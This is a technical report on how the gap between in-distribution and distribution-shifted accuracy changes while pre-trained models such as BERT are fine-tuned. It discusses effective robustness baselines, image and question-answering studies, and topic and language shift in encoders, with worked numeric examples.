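# How the gap between in-distribution and shifted test accuracy changes while a pre-trained language model is fine-tuned

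## What the gap is and how it is measured during training

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of unlabelled text but has not yet been trained for a particular task. Fine-tuning trains it for one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Developers give the model labelled examples and adjust its weights until its answers match the labels. The fine-tuned model usually does well on new examples from the same source and worse on examples from elsewhere, such as a new topic, another language or a different kind of writing. This report is about the gap between those two accuracy scores. The gap grows and shrinks during fine-tuning, but many evaluations report only its size at the end. A developer who saves copies of the model along the way can choose an earlier copy instead of the final one.

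### How fine-tuning works

Most of the terms used here can be explained with BERT, a model from Google. In the main part of its pre-training, described in *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and a collection of books, hid most of a random 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained the network to predict the originals. BERT is an encoder, a network that turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. To classify texts, Devlin and colleagues added a classification head for each task, a small layer that converts a vector into a score for each possible label. In the larger version of BERT, a head for two labels has 2,048 of the 340 million weights. Fine-tuning starts with random weights in the head and pre-trained weights everywhere else, and updates them all together.

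At each step of fine-tuning, the model processes a small batch of examples, a loss function measures how far its answers are from the labels, and the training algorithm moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of that move. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 examples and learning rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005.

An epoch is one full pass through the training set, and fine-tuning ran for three. Three epochs take nearly 37,000 steps on MNLI, a dataset of about 392,000 sentence pairs for which the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They take about 235 steps on RTE, a much smaller dataset for a similar task. Because one epoch can be about 80 steps or 12,000, a study that plots its results by epoch is hard to compare with one that plots them by step.

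A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers test a series of checkpoints to get a trajectory, a score plotted against training time, and its shape depends on how often they test. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) compared testing BERT once at the end, after each of three epochs, and ten times per epoch. The best score on validation data (held-out examples used for choices such as which checkpoint to keep) rose with the number of tests. This is partly because the best of thirty scores cannot be lower than the best of three among them. But frequent testing can also detect a peak that comes and goes within the first epoch, which researchers would miss if they first tested at the end of that epoch.

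The seed is the number that initializes a computer's random-number generator. In fine-tuning, it determines the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the seeds, and found that the starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the spread of scores. The standard deviation across runs was 6.9 percentage points on RTE and 0.28 on a sentiment task with 67,000 training examples. Some runs on the small datasets never learned the task and scored about as well as always guessing the most common label. This variation appeared on ordinary validation data, without any distribution shift, so a single run's curve is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

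### Two gaps with nearly the same name

The older "generalization gap" in machine learning is accuracy on the training examples minus accuracy on held-out examples from the same source. It measures how far a model has memorised instead of learning something reusable. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes three image classifiers that all scored close to 100% on their training images but 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1% on test images, giving gaps of roughly 45, 29 and 15 points. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) tracks this older gap through training, using loss instead of accuracy, and does not cover shifted data.

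The shift gap is accuracy on the in-distribution (ID) test set, the held-out examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, minus accuracy on a shifted test set, also called out-of-distribution (OOD). The older generalization gap is training accuracy minus ID test accuracy. If a model scores 99% on its training examples, 85% on the ID test set and 70% on the shifted one, its generalization gap is 14 points and its shift gap is 15. Either gap can change while the other stays the same. The literature does not use the two names consistently. *Dive into the Chasm* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2024) uses "generalization gap" for the difference in test performance between familiar and unfamiliar topics, which is a shift gap in the sense used here.

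### What counts as a shift

Waldis and colleagues study a shift in topic. Their main dataset contains 25,492 arguments on eight topics, with each argument labelled as for, against or neutral. In the shifted setting, they train the model on some topics and test it on others, which keeps the task the same but changes much of the vocabulary. For example, they might train it on arguments about nuclear energy and test it on arguments about gun control.

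When the shift is in language, researchers typically fine-tune a multilingual model on English examples and test it on other languages. XNLI, for instance, extends the MNLI task to 15 languages, including Swahili and Urdu. In *XTREME*, Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) assembled nine such tasks covering 40 languages. They summarised the results with the "cross-lingual transfer gap", which *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) restates as the English score minus the average score in the other languages. Hu and colleagues also found differences that this average does not show, with reasonable transfer to most Indo-European languages and weaker results for the families that include Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Swahili.

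"Domain" is a looser term that usually means a body of text with its own subject matter and style. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) train sentiment classifiers on reviews of one subject, such as books, and test them on reviews of another, such as household appliances or airlines.

A challenge set tests whether a model relies on a particular shortcut. The best known is HANS, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). A model fine-tuned on MNLI can do well by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, because MNLI contains 2,158 examples that fit this shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. HANS includes pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", which use the same words although the first does not imply the second.

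In all of these cases, the right answer to a given input should stay the same, and only the mix of inputs changes. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, write the distribution of the data as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where x is the input and y the label. A covariate shift changes p(x), the distribution of inputs. A label shift changes p(y|x), the rule that connects inputs to answers. Their example of a changed rule is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Testing a model on a changed rule can be unfair, because the phrase alone doesn't show which rule applies. If the input also names the product, or a prompt states the new rule, the model has the information it needs and a wrong answer is a real failure.

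For every kind of shift, "shifted" means different from the fine-tuning data, but the pre-training data may have included similar text. Multilingual BERT, for example, was pre-trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. When developers fine-tune it on English alone, text in the other 103 languages counts as shifted, even though the model was pre-trained on those languages. The model therefore starts with some ability on shifted data, which fine-tuning might improve or damage.

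### Three measures

The simplest measure is shifted accuracy, the percentage of shifted test examples that a model gets right. (Some studies instead use F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.) Users with shifted data care about this number, but it alone cannot separate robustness from general competence. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model's shifted accuracy is one point higher, but its accuracy falls by 14 points under the shift, while the first model's falls by only 5. Similarly, a late checkpoint can beat an early one on shifted data simply because it has become better at the task overall.

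Average accuracy can also mislead, because it could stay flat across checkpoints while accuracy on different parts of the test set changes greatly in opposite directions. In half of the HANS examples, the first sentence implies the second, and McCoy and colleagues found their models nearly perfect on those. On the other half, where the shortcut fails, accuracy was mostly under 10%. A model that answered "implies" every time would average 50% over the whole set, the same as random guessing. Accuracy also varied within the second half, where BERT got 39% of one sentence type right and none of the pairs that swap subject and object.

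The shift gap takes ID accuracy into account but doesn't show how high either accuracy is. Waldis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen vectors of several pre-trained models and tested them on familiar and new topics. For judging whether an argument was for or against, BERT scored an F1 of 56.9 on familiar topics and 43.0 on new ones, a gap of 13.9. ELECTRA, another encoder of about the same size, scored 46.6 and 43.1, a gap of 3.5. The two models did about equally well on new topics, so the smaller gap that makes ELECTRA look far more robust comes from its lower score on familiar topics.

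Calderon and colleagues raise a different objection, that a drop may only mean the new test is harder. Take a model that scores 90 on its own domain A and 75 on domain B, a drop of 15. If a model trained on B itself would reach only 80 there, just 5 of those points are a failure to transfer. Now take a domain C where the first model also scores 75 but a model trained on C would score 70. The observed drop is again 15, and yet the outsider beats the native. They call the observed drop the source drop and the shortfall against a native model the target drop, and the two differ by exactly the difference in difficulty between the domains:

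source drop = target drop + (source model's score at home − target model's score at home)

For B that is 15 = 5 + 10, and for C it is 15 = −5 + 20. Across their fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty accounted for at least three quarters of the variation in the source drop on five of seven tasks. Some of that follows from the equation, since difficulty is one of its two terms, but we still can't tell much about robustness from the size of a shift gap without measuring how hard the shifted test is. The problem is milder within a single run. Both test sets stay the same at every checkpoint, so difficulty explains the gap's size better than its changes.

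Effective robustness, the third measure, is an attempt to take general competence out of the comparison. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers and noticed that, for models with no special protection against shift, ID accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly on some test sets. That regularity gives a baseline. In the notation of Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, the effective robustness of a model f is

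ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

where acc_out is shifted accuracy, acc_in is ID accuracy, and β gives the shifted accuracy to expect of an ordinary model with that ID accuracy. Researchers obtain β by fitting a straight line to the scores of many models that have finished training. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

Andreassen and colleagues apply the logit function, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), to the accuracies before fitting the line, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and the relation bends near that limit. The logit stretches the scale near both ends, so a rise from 98% to 99% becomes a much larger change than a rise from 50% to 51%. After the fit, they convert the result back to a percentage. They compared scalings for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1, a second test set that other researchers had collected by nearly the same procedure. A straight line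 explained 98.1% of the variance in raw accuracies and 99.8% after the logit. The probit, a similar function based on the normal distribution, reached 99.6%. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses the probit, and its baseline includes only models trained from scratch.

The published line for the CIFAR pair has slope 0.8318 and intercept −0.4736. For an ordinary model with 80% ID accuracy, logit(0.80) is ln 4, or 1.386. Multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives 0.680, which converts back to 66.4%. The same calculation for 95% gives 87.8%. Now take two invented checkpoints from one fine-tuning run:

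| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Shift gap | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 66.4% | +3.6 |
| Late | 95% | 88% | 7 points | 87.8% | +0.2 |

The late checkpoint has higher shifted accuracy and a smaller gap, but the early checkpoint has higher effective robustness. An ordinary model with 80% in-distribution accuracy has a gap of 13.6 points, while the early checkpoint's gap is only 10, so its effective robustness is +3.6 points. An ordinary model at 95% has a gap of 7.2 points and the late checkpoint's gap is 7, so its effective robustness is +0.2 points. This is indistinguishable from zero, because sampling error alone is about 0.7 points at this level on a shifted test set of 2,000 examples. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness fades in this way in real image models.

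This is not a reason to use the early checkpoint, whose accuracy on the shifted data is 18 points lower. Effective robustness alone doesn't show this, so Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a treatment produces. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial tampering with their inputs averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

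The baseline also has weaknesses. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared image models trained on ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with models trained on captioned photographs from YFCC. The caption-trained models looked more robust when the ID test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was drawn from YFCC. In each case, the group that had not trained on the ID test's source scored lower on that test, so the baseline predicted lower shifted accuracy for it. Shi and colleagues propose predicting shifted accuracy from both ID tests at once. On another shifted test set, a version of this correction cut the apparent advantage of ImageNet-trained models over the baseline from 3.9 points to 0.6. The problem seems relevant to fine-tuning as well, since an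 early checkpoint's abilities still come mostly from its pre-training data, and some of its effective robustness may be the same artefact. The line can also fail for the most accurate models. In *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), which reports on nearly 1,000 image models, shifted performance among the most accurate rises faster than the line predicts.

### How a gap widens

The gap can widen whether shifted accuracy falls or rises. If a run goes from 80% ID and 70% shifted accuracy to 90% and 65%, the gap grows from 10 points to 25, and the earlier checkpoint is better for shifted data. If a run goes from 60% and 52% to 80% and 68%, the gap grows from 8 points to 12 because ID accuracy improves faster, but the later checkpoint is 16 points better on the shifted test. A plot of the gap alone rises in both cases, so it is little help in choosing a checkpoint unless the two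 accuracies are shown with it.

Some harmless widening is almost unavoidable at the start of fine-tuning. A new classification head begins with random weights, so both accuracies start near chance and the gap starts near zero, regardless of the encoder's quality. Ordinary improvement can then widen the gap. For a model exactly on the CIFAR line, the gap grows from about 1 point at 10% ID accuracy to 11.6 at 50% and 14.2 at 70%, then shrinks to 13.6 at 80% and 7.2 at 95%. The model's effective robustness is zero throughout. A failed run, like those Dodge and colleagues saw on small datasets, can have no gap at all. If the model gives the same answer to every input, and that answer is equally common in both test sets, the two accuracies are identical.

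## Tracking robustness against a baseline of finished models

The gap between in-distribution and shifted accuracy can widen for harmless reasons, so in 2021 Andreassen and colleagues tracked effective robustness instead, which is how far a checkpoint's shifted accuracy exceeds what finished models with the same in-distribution accuracy usually reach. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then faded, while accuracy on both test sets kept improving. They studied image classifiers, so their results are at best an analogy for language models, but nobody seems to have published the same measurement for a language model.

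### Image classifiers, epoch by epoch

Six of the networks were standard image classifiers, from the small AlexNet to the much larger Wide ResNet-50-2, pre-trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. Andreassen and colleagues gave each one a new, random final layer for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned it for 100 epochs. The other networks were Big Transfer (BiT) models, a Google family in several sizes, pre-trained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT, Google's internal set of 300 million images. The team fine-tuned these on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For comparison, they also trained networks of the same designs from random weights.

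After every epoch they tested the network on ordinary and shifted images. The shifted set for CIFAR-10 was CIFAR-10.1. ImageNet had three shifted sets: ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure; ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings; and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The baseline came from published scores of finished models on the original and re-collected test sets.

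All the pre-trained networks rose above the baseline during fine-tuning and then sank back towards it, while the randomly initialised ones stayed close to it throughout. Networks trained from scratch pass through the same middling accuracies, so being half-trained is evidently not enough to produce the peak. The result held across learning rates and two loss functions. However, the plots show effective robustness against ID accuracy, so they don't show how many steps a network took to reach its peak. An epoch on CIFAR-10 was about 780 steps for the six standard networks, so a very early peak could have been missed.

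The amount of robustness lost during fine-tuning depended on the shifted test set. One large BiT model, pre-trained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet, ended up roughly on the baseline for ImageNetV2 but still above it for ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The model's weights were the same in each case, so the difference must come from the test sets and their baselines. Andreassen and colleagues had no explanation for it. They listed this dependence on the shift among their main findings when they published the paper in a journal in 2022.

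A network with a random final layer starts fine-tuning with near zero effective robustness because it can't yet do the task. Andreassen and colleagues used a hand-made list matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's to test a BiT model with its original final layer. Before any fine-tuning, the model already had about as much effective robustness as CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images and known for being unusually robust. So the early rise in effective robustness seems to come from the new layer learning to use robustness that was already in the network. A language model that answers a prompt in words needs no new layer, so it may not show this rise.

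Every baseline model mislabelled the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. The BiT model labelled about a tenth of these correctly when its effective robustness peaked. The researchers looked through all 237 of those images and found no pattern. By the end of fine-tuning, the model's correct and incorrect predictions overlapped with those of the baseline models about as much as the baseline models' predictions overlapped with each other. It became more like them as it lost effective robustness, even though its overall performance improved.

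### Part of the peak is arithmetic

An appendix to the paper includes the qualification that effective robustness would rise and then fall even for a model with identical accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. Such a model's effective robustness equals the whole gap that an ordinary model would have at the same ID accuracy, and on the CIFAR line that gap widens and then narrows as ID accuracy rises.

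Andreassen and colleagues therefore divided effective robustness by the expected gap to get the share of that gap a model has closed. On this scale, the BiT models mostly declined throughout fine-tuning. For example, a checkpoint with 80% ID accuracy and 3.6 points of effective robustness has closed 26% of the expected gap, while one with 95% and 0.2 points has closed 3%. Because the peak in the middle mostly disappears after this correction, its exact position is a poor guide to when to stop training.

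A second example in the appendix shows that a mixture of two models can have effective robustness even though mixing them does nothing to make them more robust. Both are ordinary models on the CIFAR line, one guessing at random with 10% accuracy and the other with 95% accuracy, and a coin toss decides which of them answers for each image. The mixture gets 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and about 48.5% on CIFAR-10.1, the average of the two models' scores on each test set. According to the line, an ordinary model with 52.5% on CIFAR-10 would get 40.4% on CIFAR-10.1. The mixture has +8.1 points of effective robustness only because the line is curved when converted back to ordinary percentages.

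A half-trained network could resemble such a mixture if it had fully learned some kinds of image but still classified others at chance accuracy. The networks trained from scratch showed no comparable peak, which is evidence against this as a general explanation. But a pre-trained network with a new final layer may learn in a different order, so some of its peak could still arise this way.

### What raises the peak

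Bigger networks had higher peaks. The evidence is cleaner for the BiT models, which share a basic design, than for the six standard networks, which differ in many ways besides size. More and broader pre-training data also raised the peak. On CIFAR-10, the larger BiT models pre-trained on JFT peaked highest, and those pre-trained on ImageNet alone peaked lowest. The exception was the smallest BiT model pre-trained on ImageNet alone, which peaked higher than models of its size with more data and bigger models with the same data. Andreassen and colleagues could not explain this result.

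Pre-training models on random fractions of JFT varied the amount of data without changing its source. Peak robustness rose with the size of the fraction up to about 32 million images and then levelled off, perhaps because all these models had the same number of pre-training steps and could not make full use of the larger fractions. Models that went from ImageNet-21k to the narrower ImageNet before being trained on CIFAR-10 peaked about one point lower than models that skipped the intermediate step. The same might happen to a language model that goes through several rounds of fine-tuning, though the image experiments don't test that.

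The choice of fine-tuning data also affected robustness. The team ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how consistently networks classify them correctly, then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random images. The hardest images gave the highest effective robustness but lower final accuracy than the random ones. The higher robustness may be because CIFAR-10.1 contains harder images than CIFAR-10, which would make a hard training set more similar to the test set. These were single runs. Attempts to combine high robustness with high accuracy failed. Gradually removing the easy images had no effect on robustness, and switching to hard images at the end raised robustness but lowered ID accuracy.

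### Remembering the old data did not help

Forgetting might explain the loss of robustness. A network that trains on a new task often gets worse at its old one, and it might also lose whatever made it robust. Andreassen and colleagues tested this with replay, which mixes pre-training data into the fine-tuning. They took a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, gave it separate final layers for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and trained it on both at once, with 1, 10 or 100 batches of ImageNet images for every batch from CIFAR-10.

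Replay prevented most of the forgetting. The network's ImageNet accuracy was 69% before fine-tuning. Without replay it had dropped to 39% by the time the network reached 92% on CIFAR-10, and with replay it was still 63% at the end of training. But effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 faded just as it had without replay, at all three mixing ratios.

This result comes from one small network and one mild shift, and accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes may have little to do with handling CIFAR-10.1. Stronger evidence against forgetting comes from the paper's pre-trained BiT models, for which the team trained only the final layer and froze the rest. Frozen layers can't forget, and they can't undergo feature distortion, a leading theoretical explanation for falling shifted accuracy. Effective robustness still rose and then faded. For the six standard networks, the team tried both methods, and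 training the whole network gave about the same effective robustness as training only the last layer, with higher final accuracy.

So the fading can happen without any change in the features, if the final layer weights them differently, presumably by giving more weight to whatever works best for the fine-tuning data. Replay can still help language models. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, with a version that keeps a fixed share of pre-training text in the mix. With learning rates chosen for ID performance, replay kept that performance strong and reduced what the paper calls "degradation from overtraining". This result is about performance itself, and a method could well protect a model's shifted accuracy but still leave the model on the baseline.

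### Question answering: the nearest language evidence

The closest thing to this work in language is *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), which compares more than 350 finished models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. The ID test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The 15 shifted sets included questions about news articles, Amazon reviews, medical papers and film plots. Scores are F1, which here measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the right one.

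Their baseline is a line through the fully fine-tuned models, which therefore have about zero effective robustness on average. The other models differ in how the researchers adapted them to the task:

| Method | What the model gets | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A passage and a question, with no training on the task | Above the baseline |
| In-context learning | One or four solved examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights | Above the baseline |
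| Few-shot prompt fine-tuning | Training on 16 to 1,024 examples to write out the answer, with no new layer | Above the baseline, and higher than other fine-tuning methods |
| Few-shot fine-tuning with a new layer | Training on 16 to 1,024 examples to mark the answer in the passage | Close to the baseline |
| Full fine-tuning with a new layer | Training on the whole SQuAD training set to mark the answer | The baseline itself |

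Updating only a small share of the weights, with methods such as adapters and LoRA, produced models about as robust as updating all of them did. Two techniques designed to increase robustness made no noticeable difference. Robustness seems to depend more on whether the model keeps answering in words, as it did in pre-training, or gets a new layer for marking answers. This fits the idea that robustness comes from pre-training and that some ways of adapting a model preserve more of it.

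High effective robustness again did not guarantee a higher score on the shifted sets. On SQuAD, the best fully fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher than the best in-context model, but the two did about equally well on the shifted sets. The averages also hide some exceptions. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results, the only zero-shot and in-context models with effective robustness were two large ones, GPT-J and OPT-175B.

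The closest result to a trajectory comes from the few-shot GPT models, which Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned on 16 examples, 32 examples, and so on up to 1,024. As the number of examples grew, the models improved on SQuAD and their effective robustness fell. This resembles the second half of the image curve, where a model returns to the baseline as it learns the task, but it may not reflect what happens to a language model within a single fine-tuning run.

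But each point on that plot is a separate model that has finished training. Each GPT model went through its examples ten times while the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, so the 16-example model trained on the same few questions repeatedly. A checkpoint from early in a run on 1,024 examples might have processed just as many questions, but nearly all of them would be different, and the learning rate would still be high. The two models could have the same SQuAD score despite this difference in training.

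Runs with more examples also trained for longer. Ten passes through 16 examples is 160 examples processed, compared with 10,240 for the largest set. The fall in robustness could therefore come from more varied data or from much more training. Separating the two would require holding the number of updates fixed while varying the number of distinct examples, and also saving checkpoints within each run.

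*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) uses a similar design for a different purpose. It trains models on samples of different sizes and interpolates between their scores to estimate shifted performance at each level of ID performance. This is a sensible way to compare two models at equal ID accuracy when no pair matches exactly. The interpolated curve resembles a training run, but it joins the scores of separately trained models and does not follow any single model through training.

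### When "robustness" means accuracy

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) did follow individual runs, and its results appear to conflict with those of Andreassen and colleagues. It compares seven ways of fine-tuning a vision transformer, an image model with the same basic architecture as most language models. The researchers used DomainNet, which contains about 587,000 images in six styles, such as clip art, sketches and photographs. They fine-tuned on one style and tested on the others, at first every 200 steps. Full fine-tuning reached 73% on what they call OOD robustness, while linear probing, which trains only the final layer, reached 61%. The score rose early, levelled off, and declined slightly after convergence.

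Li and colleagues use "robustness" differently. They give no formula, but they describe it as performance on unseen styles and subtract no baseline, so it appears to be plain shifted accuracy. The 73% and 61% are the highest values reached during each run, averaged over the six training styles. They correspond to the best checkpoints a developer could have picked using labelled shifted data, and the final models may have done a little worse.

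This view makes the two studies compatible. Andreassen and colleagues also found that shifted accuracy kept improving along with ID accuracy. In their experiments, training only the last layer gave similar effective robustness but lower final accuracy, which would produce the kind of deficit that linear probing shows on DomainNet. The 12-point difference might be entirely due to a difference in general competence, but we can't tell without a set of finished models to compare against.

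Differences between training styles are even harder to interpret, because each group of models was tested on a different set of styles. Models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on photographs averaged 64% on the other styles, while those fine-tuned on infographics averaged 73%, even though photographs are closest to the pre-training data. Of these two groups, only the infographic models were tested on photographs, which are probably the easiest style for a network pre-trained on photographs.

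### Recent work on language models

The closest recent study of language models is *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* by Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM models on up to 128 examples from MNLI or the similar dataset SNLI, and tested checkpoints on seven shifted sets. For each shifted set, they fitted a curve that predicts shifted accuracy from ID accuracy, then calculated each checkpoint's residual, which is its actual shifted accuracy minus the predicted value. They note that Taori and colleagues had analysed the same quantity under the name effective robustness.

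Boglioni and colleagues, however, fitted their curve to the fine-tuning checkpoints themselves, pooled over three runs, rather than to an independent collection of finished models. The residuals therefore average roughly zero at every level of ID accuracy. If a model were unusually robust in the middle of fine-tuning and ordinary at the end, the curve would bend to fit those mid-run checkpoints, and the pattern that Andreassen and colleagues found would disappear from the residuals.

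The method suits Boglioni and colleagues' question of whether a checkpoint that does unexpectedly well on one shifted set also does so on others. It often doesn't. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the residuals for SNLI and PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, had a correlation of +0.78 in SmolLM 3B and −0.88 in OLMo2 32B. A language model's effective robustness curve could therefore look quite different depending on which shifted set a researcher chose.

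As of late 2026, no study seems to have plotted effective robustness through the fine-tuning of a language model against a baseline of finished models. Other recent work reports raw shifted scores instead. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved in-distribution performance but came with a large drop in shifted performance. That is a worse outcome than in the image experiments, where the models lost their advantage over the baseline but still improved on shifted data.

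### The baseline decides what zero means

The two main studies also use different baselines. Andreassen and colleagues' ImageNet baseline consists of standard models fully trained on ImageNet, so a score of zero means that a fine-tuned model is no more robust than those. For Awadalla and colleagues, zero means being as robust as a typical fully fine-tuned language model, which has already benefited from pre-training. Their fully fine-tuned models score about zero because such models define the baseline. We can't tell from this result whether pre-training leaves a lasting advantage over training from scratch, since the baseline includes no models trained from scratch.

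The lower part of the line is a weak point for any study of trajectories, because early checkpoints have low accuracy and few researchers publish finished models that are bad at their task. To fill out this region, Andreassen and colleagues added several low-accuracy models from scikit-learn, a library of mostly simpler machine-learning methods. A half-trained deep network is very different from a finished simple classifier, but the networks they trained from scratch stayed near the line, which gives some support to the comparison. A language study would need a similar control.

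Measuring robustness against a baseline of finished models requires their in-distribution (ID) and shifted accuracies to follow a line. For question answering, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models built on different language models fall on the same line, unlike comparable vision models, possibly because the language models' pre-training data are more alike. *GLUE-X* (2022), a benchmark of shifted tests for language understanding, finds a linear relation overall but an extremely weak one for MRPC and QQP, two paraphrase-recognition tasks. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects cases in which models with better ID scores do worse under shift. In such cases, a rising baseline fitted to other models would make models with low ID scores look robust only because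 those scores are low.

Shi and colleagues proposed a correction that uses one ID test for each source of training data, but it is hard to apply to fine-tuned language models. It would require training more models to fit the baseline, and it isn't clear what an ID test for the pre-training data would be, since most of that text has no task labels.

A rising score on shifted data can reflect both improvement at the task and unusual robustness to the shift, and this design can separate the two if the baseline is suitable. It can't explain why the extra robustness fades, and the amount of fading depends on which models form the baseline. If Awadalla and colleagues had fitted their line to the few-shot prompt-tuned models instead, those models would have had robustness scores of about zero, and the fully fine-tuned models would have scored below zero with the same answers.

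## Encoders tested on new topics and new languages

Studies of encoders mostly report raw scores on familiar and shifted data, without comparing them to a baseline of finished models. On new topics, five models scored higher after fine-tuning than before it, and the gap narrowed on average. On new languages, accuracy often kept changing after English accuracy had levelled off, and in some languages it fell. A developer with labelled data only in English can't measure these changes, so much of the research is about how to choose a checkpoint without measuring them.

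### New topics, before and after fine-tuning

Waldis and colleagues compared five models before and after fine-tuning on stance detection, which here means labelling arguments on eight topics as for, against or neutral. The score before fine-tuning comes from a linear classifier on the frozen model's vectors. For the score after, they fine-tuned the whole model for five epochs and kept the epoch with the best validation score. Each F1 score below is an average over nine runs, from three data splits with three seeds each. Four of the models are encoders only, while BART also has a decoder, which generates text.

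| Model | Frozen: familiar / new topics | Gap | Fine-tuned: familiar / new topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 54.8 / 45.9 | 8.9 | 55.4 / 51.4 | 4.0 |
| BART | 60.8 / 44.4 | 16.4 | 69.8 / 61.9 | 7.9 |
| BERT | 56.9 / 43.0 | 13.9 | 67.2 / 56.6 | 10.6 |
| DeBERTa | 59.8 / 45.8 | 14.0 | 70.1 / 55.9 | 14.2 |
| RoBERTa | 51.8 / 40.1 | 11.7 | 68.9 / 55.5 | 13.4 |
| Average | 56.8 / 43.8 | 13.0 | 66.3 / 56.3 | 10.0 |

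The average gap fell from 13 points to 10 because scores rose by 12.4 points on new topics and by only 9.5 on familiar ones. The gap shrank for ALBERT, BART and BERT, but it barely changed for DeBERTa and grew for RoBERTa. BART alone accounts for more than half of the average change.

Fine-tuning raised ALBERT's familiar-topic score by 0.6 points, compared with 9 to 17 for the other encoders. Some of its runs may have failed, which would make its average gap look small. Without ALBERT, the gap still narrows, from 14.0 points to 11.5.

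The frozen score is the end result of a different and weaker way of training, so it is not an earlier point on the fine-tuning curve. Fine-tuning starts with a random classification head and a gap near zero. Over the five epochs, the gap could have grown steadily or peaked and then shrunk.

The two scores in each pair also come from separate models, one trained on arguments from all eight topics and the other trained on some of the topics and tested on others. Over the three splits, each setting tests every argument exactly once, so the new-topic test is no harder than the familiar one. This mostly answers the objection from Calderon and colleagues that a gap may only reflect a harder test. But a developer choosing among checkpoints has a single model, and no single model here has both scores.

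The validation data can also affect the gap. For the new-topic models, Waldis and colleagues took it from a third group of topics that appeared in neither the training set nor the test set, so they kept the epoch that performed best on unfamiliar topics. A developer whose validation data covers only the training topics might keep a different epoch and end up with a larger gap.

Part of the gap is already in the pre-trained vectors, and a bigger model doesn't remove it. A linear classifier on the frozen 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 66.8 on familiar topics and 44.2 on new ones. It beat frozen BART by 6 points on familiar topics but did no better on new ones. The large model Pythia had a gap of 23.6 points, while a version pre-trained on deduplicated text had a gap of 15.7.

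### What fine-tuning erased

Waldis and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models still encoded basic linguistic information. They froze each model and trained new linear classifiers to identify parts of speech, grammatical relations between words, and types of named entity, such as people and organisations. Average F1 on these three tasks was lower than for the pre-trained models, by 20.4 points in the familiar-topic setting and 17.1 points in the new-topic setting.

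BERT lost the least, 10.4 points in the first setting and 8.2 in the second. RoBERTa lost the most. The paper reports its averages as 27.2 and 23.5, but the individual scores give 32.7 and 29.3. ALBERT lost 30.8 points in the familiar-topic setting but only 15.8 in the new-topic one, less than BART or DeBERTa.

The paper concludes that training on familiar topics erases more linguistic information. That difference comes almost entirely from ALBERT. With RoBERTa's averages corrected, the other four models lost 19.2 points in one setting and 18.9 in the other. Two of them, BART and DeBERTa, lost more in the new-topic setting.

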